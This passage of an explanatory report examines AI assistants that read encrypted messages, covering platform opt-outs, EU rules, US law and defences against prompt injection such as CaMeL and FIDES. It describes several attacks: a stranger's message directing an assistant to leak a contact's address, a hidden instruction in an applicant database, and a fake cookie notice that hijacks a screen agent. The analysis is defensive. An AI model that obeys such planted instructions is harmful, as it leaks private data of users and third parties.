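Signal has no equivalent block on the Mac. According to Pogorelec, Apple does not provide the documented tools that Signal would need to block screenshots there reliably. Signal advises people with macOS 27 to add the app to Siri's list of excluded apps. This protects messages from Siri AI but not from an agent made by another company.

On phones, the blocks cover only Signal's window, so an assistant might still get messages from notifications, stored files or accessibility permissions.

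Signal's new blocks would not have stopped Muse in the Reuters tests, because Muse read notifications on Android and Signal has no block on the Mac. Hiding message text in Android notifications, through Signal's settings, would stop Muse from reading messages there, but Bob would have to open the app to see what Alice wrote.

### What users can exclude

In iOS 27.2 (release notes published 26 October 2026), Apple added an iPhone control called Excluded Apps, which lets users choose which apps Siri, Search and suggestions can access. It replaced the older App Access controls with a single list, according to MacRumors' *Prevent Siri and Search From Accessing Specific iPhone Apps* (2026).

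The controls were confusing when Siri AI launched in September. Users who wanted to keep it away from an app had to change several settings or turn it off altogether. According to *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026), neither users nor developers could block it from reading the screen in a particular app. With the Excluded Apps setting, if Bob excludes Signal, he can't ask Siri about anything on Signal's screen. If he excludes Apple's Messages app, Siri can't read his messages aloud or answer them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which tested the setting, takes these lost features as a sign that it works.

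The same update gave Siri AI access to more information elsewhere, including photos attached in Messages, voicemails and Safari history. People who install the update without excluding anything therefore expose more information than before.

Google gives Android users less precise control. Google's *Use screen actions to chat with the Gemini mobile app* describes switches for screen text and screenshots that apply to every app. Google has since renamed the setting "Use screen and app data", but EFF found that users still can't set it for individual apps. If Bob wants Gemini to read recipes on his screen but not his messages, he has to rely on the messaging app to block it.

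A feature called Device Assistance lets Gemini read notifications, including Signal's. Bob could get the false impression that Gemini can't read anything from Signal, because Signal isn't on Gemini's list of connected apps, as it doesn't support these connections. Users can disconnect the apps on that list one at a time, but Bob can turn off Device Assistance only for all apps at once, and he then loses basic features such as setting a timer by voice. EFF thinks most people have Device Assistance on.

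Microsoft lets users filter individual apps and websites out of Recall. According to Microsoft's *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall*, website filters work only in supported browsers. Parts of a filtered site can still appear in a snapshot, for example in the browser's history or when another page embeds them, so filtering protects messages less well in a browser than in a separate app. If Bob adds a filter late, he can delete everything Recall has already saved from that app. He must use his face, fingerprint or PIN to change the settings, which makes it harder for someone else at his computer to remove a filter.

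| Control | System | What Bob can choose | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded Apps | iOS 27.2, macOS 27 | Individual apps | Other companies' assistants |
| Gemini's screen setting | Android | On or off for all apps | Notifications, which have a separate setting |
| Gemini's Device Assistance | Android | On or off for all apps | The screen, which has a separate setting |
| Recall filters | Windows 11 | Individual apps and websites | Other programs that capture the screen |

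Apple's control is the most useful of these for a messaging app because it covers access to both the app's content and its screen. But each control restricts only the system maker's own AI, so Muse could still read Signal on Bob's Mac after he excludes the app from Siri.

### The conflict with screen readers

Many AI agents rely on the same accessibility permissions as screen readers. Whittaker objects that this turns settings meant to help people into a "skeleton key" to their apps.

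Blocking screenshots can make a messaging app less accessible to people with disabilities and still fail to keep an agent out. Accessibility software that relies on images of the screen, such as some magnifiers, may stop working. An agent that gets the text through the accessibility interface doesn't need an image, so the block won't stop it.

Blocking all accessibility access would shut out blind users. Signal could instead try to recognise trusted screen readers and refuse everything else, but new or unusual assistive tools might then stop working. An AI agent can also be an assistive tool. Someone who can't use a touchscreen may depend on one to open chats and type replies, and would be worse off if Signal banned all agents.

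The operating system can better separate the two uses because it grants the permissions and can identify which program is requesting access. Apple's new permissions for agents in macOS 27.3 are a start. A good version would let a disabled person give an agent access to Signal without requiring everyone who installs a screen reader or an agent to grant it access to every app.

### What Signal and EFF want

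Whittaker demands that Apple, Google and Microsoft give developers a documented way to opt their apps out of AI access to the screen, files, notifications and other system features without damaging the apps' main functions. She also demands better documentation of how the built-in agents get data and what they do with it. Signal also wants tools to keep out agents from other companies, such as Muse.

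EFF emphasizes the user's choice more. In its campaign earlier in 2026, it asked for a simple setting that would let people keep the system's AI out of an app, even if they lost some features. Klosowski thinks Excluded Apps meets this demand. EFF also wants Google to let users turn off screen and notification reading for individual apps, and Apple to let them use only on-device AI. It argues that AI built into a device should have access to encrypted conversations only if the user opts in.

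Excluded Apps doesn't meet that last demand, because users have to opt out. It also doesn't give Signal what it wants, since Bob has to know about the setting and use it. If Apple let Signal add itself to the list, the protection would cover everyone who uses the app.

A reasonable objection to leaving the choice to developers is that the phone belongs to the user. Bob may want Siri to read Signal messages to him while he cooks. A company could also use an opt-out to protect its business, for example by preventing rival assistants from comparing prices in its shopping app. A compromise, as with Signal's own blocks, is for the developer to set the default and let the user change it after a warning. Bob would keep control, and the default would protect Alice from friends who never think about the setting.

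The companies have said little in public. *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to ‘existential threat’ to privacy app* (Starks, 2026) reported that Apple, Google and Microsoft did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the day Signal announced its blocks. Whittaker accused the system makers of adding agents "recklessly". She also wrote that she was "cautiously optimistic" because some of them, like Google and Apple, were discussing the problem with Signal, but she did not say this about Microsoft.

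Companies may answer that sealed servers already protect the messages. Whittaker replies that operating system makers would still decide how much privacy people get. Even if she is wrong about how well the hardware works, Signal can't promise its users anything about a server that another company designs and runs.

Signal's last resort would be to leave a platform. Jlund wrote in 2025 that Signal would have to stop supporting any system that was no longer suitable for private messaging. Leaving iOS or Android would cut off many of the people Signal wants to protect, so the threat is probably more useful as a way to draw attention than as a practical plan.

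### Why the EU wants rival assistants to have access

Signal wants to keep assistants out, but the European Union wants phone makers to let more of them in. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest technology companies to open parts of their platforms to competitors. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android devices, where only Google's Gemini has full access to many of the features that make an assistant useful.

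The European Commission opened proceedings on this in January 2026, published draft measures in April and adopted a binding decision on 16 July. Its *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 Android features that Google must share with rival assistants free of charge, including reading the screen, searching data that apps store on the phone and operating apps for the user.

Google has until 1 August 2027 to make almost all of these changes, and another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time. The decision can't impose a fine, and courts can still review it, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

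Rival assistants can search an app's stored data or use its built-in connections to carry out tasks, such as sending a message, only if both the user and the app's developer allow it. Signal could therefore refuse both kinds of access.

The Commission mentions the user's consent, but not the app's, both for reading the screen and for screen automation, in which an assistant opens an app in a separate virtual window and operates it in the background. Signal would still need its screenshot block to protect messages on the screen, and might have to detect many more assistants than it does now.

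Google has fiercely opposed the decision, warning that giving outside apps such deep permissions would bypass safety protections and risk a security catastrophe (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). Google also has a commercial reason to object, and its own assistant has similar weaknesses. SafeBreach showed that a message in a notification could get Gemini to open someone's windows.

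Google still has a point that more assistants bring more risk. If ten companies' assistants can read Android screens, attackers have ten products to search for flaws, and users have ten privacy policies to compare. But the decision could also improve privacy. It gives rivals the same opportunity as Google to run AI models on the phone, so a company could offer an assistant that never uploads Bob's messages. At present, such an assistant can't get the same access as Gemini.

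The Commission lets Google require rivals to meet privacy and security conditions before they use five of the most sensitive features, including screen automation and searching apps' data. Independent organisations will certify rivals alongside Google. Google must publish draft conditions by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May. The five features do not include direct, real-time access to the screen, microphone and camera, although it is at least as sensitive. Rivals will get that access under the same user consent rules as Google.

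Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this arrangement for giving Google too much control over its competitors. Google can approve the organisations that certify rival assistants, and can suspend an assistant on evidence of serious and immediate harm. Assistants must also be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is hard to test objectively. According to the analysis, the Commission insisted in an earlier decision about Apple that a platform owner should not choose which rivals get access. *Keeping the Gate* suggests that the Commission changed course because it considers AI agents riskier than the connected devices in the Apple case.

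That criticism matters for competition, but Alice is concerned that an agent on Bob's phone can read her messages without notifying her. Certification might keep a careless company's agent off his phone, but a certified agent can still read her messages this way.

The DMA doesn't appear to prevent Google from giving Signal the opt-out it wants. The decision requires equal treatment, so Google could let an app exclude every assistant, including Gemini. Google would probably break the rules if it let apps exclude only Gemini's rivals, or if it showed users alarming warnings about those rivals while quietly switching Gemini on. An opt-out that covers all assistants would also suit Signal best, since its users gain little if one assistant stops reading their messages and another continues.

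In June 2026, Apple announced that it was delaying Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU and blamed the DMA. The assistant was still unavailable there in early November. If Bob lives in Paris, his iPhone can't expose Alice's messages to Siri AI for now, but this protection could end when Apple and the Commission settle their dispute.

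## Can an assistant be built so that a malicious message cannot make it leak?

Developers can keep a malicious message from making an assistant send private data to a stranger, but the assistant will then do less for Bob. Such designs assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the AI model, so they use ordinary software around the model to limit what a fooled model can do.

Developers can also train the model to resist hidden instructions, or filter messages before the model reads them, but attackers have overcome many of these defences by adapting their text to them.

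In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set a stricter rule. Once an agent has read untrusted text (anything an attacker could have written), that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current language models, so they propose agents that do fewer things.

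### A message that asks for an address

Suppose Bob asks his assistant to summarise three unread chats. In the first, Alice tells him about her test result. In the second, his sister Carol gives him her new address. In the third, a stranger named Mallory tells the assistant to reply with Carol's address.

With no defence, a single model reads all three chats and can send messages. If it treats Mallory's text as an instruction, it sends Mallory the address through Bob's messaging app. Bob may see only an ordinary summary. Running the model on his phone or on a sealed server doesn't prevent this.

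### Asking Bob to confirm

The assistant's software could hold every outgoing message until Bob approves it. Bob asked only for a summary, so a request to send Carol's address to a stranger should look suspicious, and he will probably refuse if he reads it. But even a careful user can miss some attacks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an attacker can get a model to hide data in characters that don't appear on the screen.

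Many people don't read such requests carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about the company's programming agent, reports the largest experiment on this. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

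Anthropic used this result to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review requests badly. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. A programming command is also harder to understand than a message to a stranger. Bob would probably do better than 13.6%, but perhaps not if he had already approved 50 harmless messages that day.

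Other evidence suggests that people often approve requests out of habit. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 people who used AI agents, only three said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents damaging files. In 80 cases, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, often because the user would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than growing trust, so an assistant shouldn't relax its checks just because Bob keeps clicking "allow".

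The wording of a request also matters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) criticises requests that ask "Allow this action?" without context. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action that is acceptable by itself can complete something the user has forbidden, so even a clear description of one step can mislead. Bob might let the assistant open Carol's chat, and later let it send a short message to a new number, without connecting the two.

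A better request would tell Bob that the message contains Carol's address, that the address came from his chat with her, and that Mallory isn't in that chat. To write this reliably, the software has to track where the text came from.

### Separating the planner from the messages

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. The planner receives Bob's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. The isolated model reads the messages but has no tools. Ordinary software carries results between them. For example, it stores the isolated model's summary of the messages under a name such as "summary 1", and the planner can then have the software show "summary 1" to Bob without the planner seeing the text.

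Bob's request would then work like this:

1. The planner decides to fetch the unread chats, have the isolated model summarise them, and show Bob the result.
2. The software fetches the chats and gives them to the isolated model.
3. The isolated model writes a summary. Mallory's text may fool it, but it can't send anything.
4. The software shows Bob the summary, without automatically loading any pictures or links in it that could carry data to an outside server.

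Carol's address stays on Bob's side because no step in the plan sends a message. Mallory can still make the summary false, for example by getting the isolated model to leave out Alice's news.

This is one of six designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. The table applies them to Bob's summary.

| Design | How it works | What Mallory's message can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, but the model can't summarise messages either |
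| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its actions before it reads any messages | Distort the summary |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each chat, and the software lists the results | Distort the summary of Mallory's own chat |
| Two models | The planner never sees the messages, and the isolated model has no tools | Distort the summary |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program that the software runs | Distort the summary |
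| Context minimisation | The software removes text from the context window once the model no longer needs it | Distort the summary, since this design mainly guards against malicious text in the user's own request |

Map-reduce suits this task well, because Bob can still rely on the summaries of Alice's and Carol's chats even if Mallory manipulates the model that reads the third chat.

All these designs give less protection if Bob asks the assistant to summarise his chats and send the summary to Alice. Mallory can't change the recipient, because Alice's name came from Bob's request, but could trick the isolated model into including Carol's address in the summary. Alice would then receive information that Carol had given only to Bob. The software therefore has to control what data goes into the assistant's actions, as well as which actions it takes.

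### CaMeL: turning the request into a program

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and co-authors proposed in 2025, controls both. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that its planner writes a short program in the Python language before anything reads the messages. For Bob's second request, a simplified version might be:

```
chats = read_unread_chats()
summary = isolated_model("Summarise these chats", chats)
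send_message(recipient="Alice", text=summary)
```

An interpreter, the software that runs the program, records what each value depends on. The recipient came from Bob's request, and the summary depends on all three chats. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks a security policy, such as a rule that private data may go only to people who already have permission to read it. Alice doesn't have permission to read Carol's message, so the interpreter doesn't send her the summary.

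This check doesn't look for suspicious phrases, so Mallory gains nothing by rewording the attack. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes this as an advantage over filters, but warns that some features of Python make it hard to prove where information can flow. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on systems in which a main agent gives tasks to more specialised ones. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it.

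The few remaining attacks exploited the way agents passed text to each other. In one demonstration, a user asked an assistant to summarize job applicants' details and send the summary to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The applicant database contained a malicious instruction. The main agent included text from the database in its request to the messaging agent, which trusted the whole request. The messaging agent sent Julie the summary but also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The same could happen to Bob if one agent reads his chats and another writes his messages.

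An extended version, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents separately, and none of the attacks succeeded against it. The researchers had turned off CaMeL's policies on where data may go, so these results measure only the separation between instructions and data. One model, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak to test it properly. For the newest models, CaMeL's main benefit may therefore be that it guarantees a separation between instructions and data that the models maintain only most of the time.

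That guarantee makes the assistant less capable. In a separate test with 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by about 0.9 for those two. This is partly because the planner has to write a program to handle data it hasn't seen.

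*INFUSE* (2026) found less encouraging results for agents that run commands on a computer. It tested a simplified CaMeL-style defence and Progent, which gives an agent only the permissions its task requires. Neither measurably reduced successful attacks. *INFUSE* limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, which did not include the full CaMeL system. Still, companies that copy only part of CaMeL's design may not get the protection they expect.

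### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches two labels to each piece of data. An integrity label records whether an attacker could have influenced the data, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. The labels stay with the data as the agent uses it.

When the agent combines several pieces of data, the result takes the strictest labels. Only people who may read every source may read the result. For Bob's three chats, this gives:

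{Alice, Bob} ∩ {Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Mallory} = {Bob}

The symbol ∩ means "the people on both lists". The assistant can show the summary to Bob, but can't send it to anyone else unless he approves.

Suppose Mallory's message fools the model into trying to send Carol's address to Mallory. The software checks the recipient against the list for Carol's message, {Bob, Carol}, and blocks the outgoing message because Mallory isn't on the list. A second rule, which forbids untrusted text from triggering an important action, also blocks it. Both rules work even if the model doesn't notice the attack.

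Labels can also prevent leaks when nobody is attacking. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to answer his email. His inbox contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures from Priya and an email from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. If the agent reads both emails before replying to Marco, the label on its reply permits only Alex to read it, so the agent has to ask Alex before sending it. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the agent could have sent the reply without asking.

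FIDES also uses separate models. When the planner needs information from an untrusted message, it can have an isolated model read the message and answer only yes or no. The answer is too short to contain a malicious instruction, although an attacker may still be able to make it wrong.

The labels don't catch every indirect leak. Costa and colleagues explain that someone who can see an agent's actions may learn something from them. For example, if Bob's assistant books a visit to Alice only when her test result is positive, the booking could reveal the result.

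Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks with matching attacks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. An ordinary agent without label checks allowed 152 successful attacks. With the checks, neither the ordinary agent nor FIDES allowed any. The advantage of FIDES was that it could complete more tasks under the same rules in three of the four settings:

| Setting | Tasks completed by an ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
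|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Across the four settings, the average share of tasks completed fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. On the Slack tasks, which are the most similar to Bob's, the protected agent completed only about half as many as the unprotected one. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and some failures occurred because it confused the names of stored data. With OpenAI's o1, which is better at reasoning, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

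### When a friend's message contains the instructions

The case is harder when Bob tells his assistant, "Do whatever Alice's message says." Alice has asked him to move Friday's dinner to eight o'clock and tell the other guests.

The planner can't write a plan without knowing what Alice wants. But if it reads her message, text from outside determines what the assistant does, which is what separating the models was meant to prevent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) says that CaMeL and FIDES both face fundamental limitations when untrusted data specifies the actions a task requires.

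Bob could mark Alice as trusted, but the messaging app confirms only that the message came from her device. She may have innocently forwarded an invitation that contains Mallory's text.

Current tests barely cover this problem. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan or permissions as it works. In one of them, the user asks the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack, using details from someone else's message. A defence that failed all six tasks could still score 94%, but it would frustrate someone whose friends often ask him to do things.

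FIDES can handle some of these requests by giving the isolated model a fixed menu of actions, such as "schedule a meeting" or "forward an email". The isolated model chooses an action, and the planner carries it out. This could work for moving a dinner, but not if Alice asks for something that isn't on the menu. An attacker might also influence the choice, so every action has to be safe enough for an attacker to select.

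Xiang and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with instructions from outside:

1. **Refuse them all.** This is the safest option, but Bob has to move the dinner himself.
2. **Ask the user.** The assistant lists the instructions it has found and where each one came from. Bob can approve moving the dinner and refuse to send Carol's address.
3. **Let another model judge them.** This model sees a structured list of proposed changes, not the original message, so an attacker has less opportunity to fool it.

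The third option interrupts Bob least, but it relies on a model that can make mistakes. Xiang and colleagues accept that this rules out a complete guarantee. They argue that a general-purpose agent should aim to stop easy attacks and make the others harder to carry out, much as people expect a human assistant to avoid obvious scams but not to be infallible.

The rule on privileges that the NCSC's David C supports suggests a further limit. While the assistant follows Alice's instructions, it could be limited to her privileges. It could move a dinner she is invited to but not open Bob's chat with Carol, so Carol's address would be safe even if Mallory had written part of the message. The drawback is that Bob would have to send the address himself if Alice wanted it for a birthday card.

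Agents that operate apps through the screen are harder to protect, because a click can open a chat, delete it or send a message, depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to this kind of agent by having the planner prepare for many possible screens. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five in AgentDojo. With this design, the strongest models kept at most 57% of their usual performance.

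Attackers could still mislead the model that reads the screen. In one attack, the agent's plan included closing cookie notices, so a fake notice inside an advertisement was able to send it to a malicious website. This is a particular concern for agents that read the screen, as Muse did on a Mac.

### Read-only access and other simple limits

Developers can prevent many leaks without building a system as complicated as CaMeL. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

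- it processes untrusted text
- it can access private data or sensitive systems
- it can communicate with the outside world or change something

The list resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its last item is broader because it covers actions such as deleting a message as well as sending one. A session means one use of a context window, so an agent that restarts with an empty window can have a different pair of properties.

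Applied to Bob's assistant, this kind of rule could mean any of the following limits:

| Limit | What happens to Mallory's request | What Bob gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The assistant can't send the address | Automatic replies |
| One chat at a time | The assistant can't see Carol's chat while it reads Mallory's | Questions that need several chats |
| Fixed recipients | The assistant can't write to Mallory, unless Mallory is on the list | Messages to new people |
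| Trusted senders only | The assistant never reads Mallory's message | Summaries of messages from anyone else |
| User confirmation | The assistant sends the address only if Bob approves | Time and attention |

Read-only access is the best choice for summaries, because an assistant doesn't need to send anything to write one. The limit also has to cover web searches and automatically loaded links and pictures. Meta notes that an agent's permissions can sometimes change partway through a session. For example, Bob's assistant could look up train times and then lose its internet access before it opens his chats.

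Limiting the assistant to one chat works only if it starts each chat with an empty context window. Otherwise, Carol's address could still be in the context when the assistant reads Mallory's message. The limit is especially useful if the assistant can reply only in the chat it is reading, because anyone who receives the reply can then usually read the information already. An exception is someone who joined a group after the earlier messages were sent. Together, the two restrictions achieve much of what FIDES does with labels.

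Letting the assistant send messages only to a fixed list of recipients offers weaker protection. If Mallory belongs to Bob's football group and the group is on the list, the assistant could post Carol's address there. An attacker could also get it to send a scam to Bob's friends, who may trust the message because it comes from him. Letting the assistant read messages only from trusted senders fails if one of them forwards a malicious message.

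Broad permissions like Android's notification access and the Mac's Full Disk Access don't set such narrow limits, so the assistant's maker has to enforce them in its own software, outside the model. Telling the model to read only one chat isn't enough, because Mallory's message could override that instruction.

People may choose narrower permissions if an app makes it easy. In *Options, Not Clicks*, participants using a tool that offered limited permissions chose them 46.3% of the time, 3.5 times as often as with ordinary permission requests. The tool also let them write rules, such as never sending a particular tax form to anyone, and enforced them while the agent worked. Bob could write a similar rule for his family's addresses.

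Meta warns that the Rule of Two doesn't prevent every kind of harm. An assistant that follows it can still make mistakes or give Bob a false summary, and a user may still approve a dangerous action without reading it.

### Which products use these defences?

Microsoft has made FIDES available to developers as an experimental feature, but it isn't a finished defence for private messages. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that the company had added FIDES to Agent Framework, its software for building agents. Microsoft also worked with GitHub to add experimental label checks to GitHub's command-line programming agent, though they don't yet cover all of that agent's tools.

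FIDES checks every tool call, and using an isolated model adds another model call. The current version also treats data from unlabeled tools as trusted and public. If a developer forgot to label the tool that reads Bob's chats, the software would treat Carol's address as public. Microsoft is considering a stricter default. With strict labels, once the agent has read untrusted text, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted unless the software removes that text. This could lead to so many requests for approval that Bob stops reading them.

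Anthropic's auto mode, by contrast, blocks actions that an AI model classifies as dangerous. The company made it the default for many users of its programming agent in August 2026 and announced in October that it would do the same in most Claude apps for individuals and small teams.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding human review would have raised the total to just under 90%. In another test, which Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models using auto mode. Anthropic acknowledges that the check doesn't eliminate the risk, and like other defences that rely on a model's judgement, it can't offer the kind of guarantee that FIDES does.

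Meta's Muse also has a separate program, called Sentinel, that checks what the agent does. According to Axios, Sentinel can allow an action, block it or ask the user. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* reports that, according to Meta, nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. A check like this can limit the damage if a message fools the agent. To reliably stop Carol's address from reaching Mallory, though, it would need information showing that the address came from Carol's chat and that Mallory wasn't in it. Without that information, the action could look like an ordinary text message sent for Bob.

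None of these defences hides messages from a company that runs the model on an ordinary server. Costa and colleagues explicitly assume that an attacker can't see what the software sends to the model. Axios reported in September that Meta was working on a version of Muse that would keep the user's virtual machine private even from Meta, and hoped to release it by the end of the year.

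## What legal protection do messages lose when an AI company can read them?

If investigators serve a court order on Signal for Alice's messages to Bob, Signal has no message content to give them. In 2016, a US grand jury demanded records about a Signal user, and Signal could produce only the dates when the user created the account and last connected. But if Bob's assistant has sent Alice's messages to an ordinary company server, the company can read them, and a court can order it to hand over whatever it has kept.

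End-to-end encryption never gave Alice a legal right to keep her messages out of court. Police with a warrant can search Bob's phone, and a court can make him testify. But once an AI company has a copy of the messages, investigators can demand it from the company instead of approaching Bob, who might object or warn Alice. US courts can also forbid the company from telling him about the demand.

A company that can read messages may also disclose them voluntarily. US law permits this in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. Christakis notes that AI companies tell the public almost nothing about their criteria for referring chats to the police, how many chats they refer or their error rates.

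### When do US police need a warrant?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, so police usually need a warrant. Under the third-party doctrine, however, people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied this rule to bank records in 1976 and to dialled phone numbers in 1979. A broad reading of the rule would leave most online data unprotected, because people have to give companies data to use online services.

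The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned records of the phone masts a suspect's phone had connected to. It held that police had conducted a search by obtaining seven days of these records. The records revealed far more than a list of phone numbers would, and the suspect hadn't shared them in any normal sense, since a phone creates them just by being on.

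The U.S. Supreme Court extended that reasoning in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a robbery had made Google identify phones near the scene. The government argued that Okello Chatrie, whom police charged, had voluntarily turned on Google's location history. The Court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining his location records was still a search. It compared the records to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

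This favours people who use AI assistants. If Bob doesn't forfeit his privacy by storing a document with Google, he probably doesn't forfeit it by asking an assistant to summarise the document. But the decision covers only location records. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) says the decision lays the groundwork for protecting other data stored online, but stresses that this is a prediction.

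The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), published eight weeks before the decision, found no federal ruling on whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. EFF argues that they do and that police need a warrant to obtain those histories. Speakers on a panel described by the law firm Perkins Coie took the same view.

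Alice's legal position is weaker than Bob's because the Court's reasoning protects what a user regards as his own, and her message would be in Bob's account with a company she may never have used. US courts generally let people challenge only searches that violate their own rights, and several have held that a sender loses her expectation of privacy once a message reaches the recipient. If police searched Bob's assistant logs without a warrant and found something incriminating about Alice, Bob might be able to challenge the search even though Alice could not.

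### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 gives some protection regardless of how courts interpret the Constitution. It restricts what companies that carry or store communications may disclose. Police can get basic account details with a subpoena, but in practice they usually need a warrant for message content.

*Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that the Act covers both what people type into a chatbot and the chatbot's replies. For more than 20 years, courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though no human is at the other end. They have also treated search queries as content.

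The US government seems to agree. In 2025, federal investigators cited the Act when they obtained a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, though Pfefferkorn concedes that they may just have copied standard wording. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts from xAI. OpenAI says it gives content to police only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. xAI's policy is less clear, because it also mentions subpoenas and other court orders.

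The Act could protect Alice more than the Fourth Amendment does, because it restricts disclosure of a message's content no matter whose account it is in. However, it lets a company disclose a message if either the sender or the recipient consents, so Bob could agree without asking her.

The Act's rule for companies that store or process data remotely applies only if they aren't authorised to access the content for services other than storage or processing. If Bob's terms let an AI company use his chats for advertising, someone seeking the chats could argue that this rule doesn't apply. The Act's separate rule for communications services might still cover the company.

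### Searching for an unknown person

The 2025 warrant required OpenAI to identify the user who had entered a specific prompt around 18 April 2025. Child exploitation investigators knew the suspect only by an online username, but the suspect had told an undercover agent about the prompt, which asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*.

That warrant sought one person, but a broader one could demand the names of everyone who had typed certain words. Pfefferkorn urges AI companies to refuse such demands. If an assistant also stored incoming messages, a search for a phrase could identify people who had only received it.

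Warrants for location data show how quickly this kind of demand can grow. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, Google received its first warrant for data on phones near a crime scene in 2016, then received 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025, Google moved users' location history onto their devices, and it says it can no longer answer these warrants. By contrast, an assistant that uploads encrypted messages creates a central collection that the messaging company never had.

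### The New York Times case

People can lose control of their chats through a lawsuit that doesn't involve them. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and other news organisations brought similar claims. The plaintiffs wanted to check ChatGPT's answers for copies of their articles and worried that OpenAI was deleting the evidence.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered most consumer chats, including temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. If Bob had pasted Alice's message into a temporary chat that June, OpenAI would have had to keep it past the usual deletion date.

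OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved in October. The logs OpenAI had already set aside remained available for the case. FRB Law's *The Surveillance State* argues that the preservation order amounted to a seizure of everyone's chats, and that the government should need a specific warrant to use any of them.

The order to preserve chats did not itself give outsiders access, but in December 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to give the other side's lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Within three months, according to Christakis, the demand had grown to more than 100 million. Most belonged to people with no connection to the lawsuit.

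Removing identifying details protects Bob better than Alice, whose name could appear anywhere in the text.

The case concerned conversations with ChatGPT, not messages that an agent collects from someone's phone. A court might treat those messages differently, because the people who sent them never accepted OpenAI's terms.

### Does using an assistant give up legal privilege?

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. It doesn't cover most messages between friends, so Alice's news about her test result has no privilege to lose. Privilege would matter if Alice were Bob's lawyer and his AI assistant read her advice.

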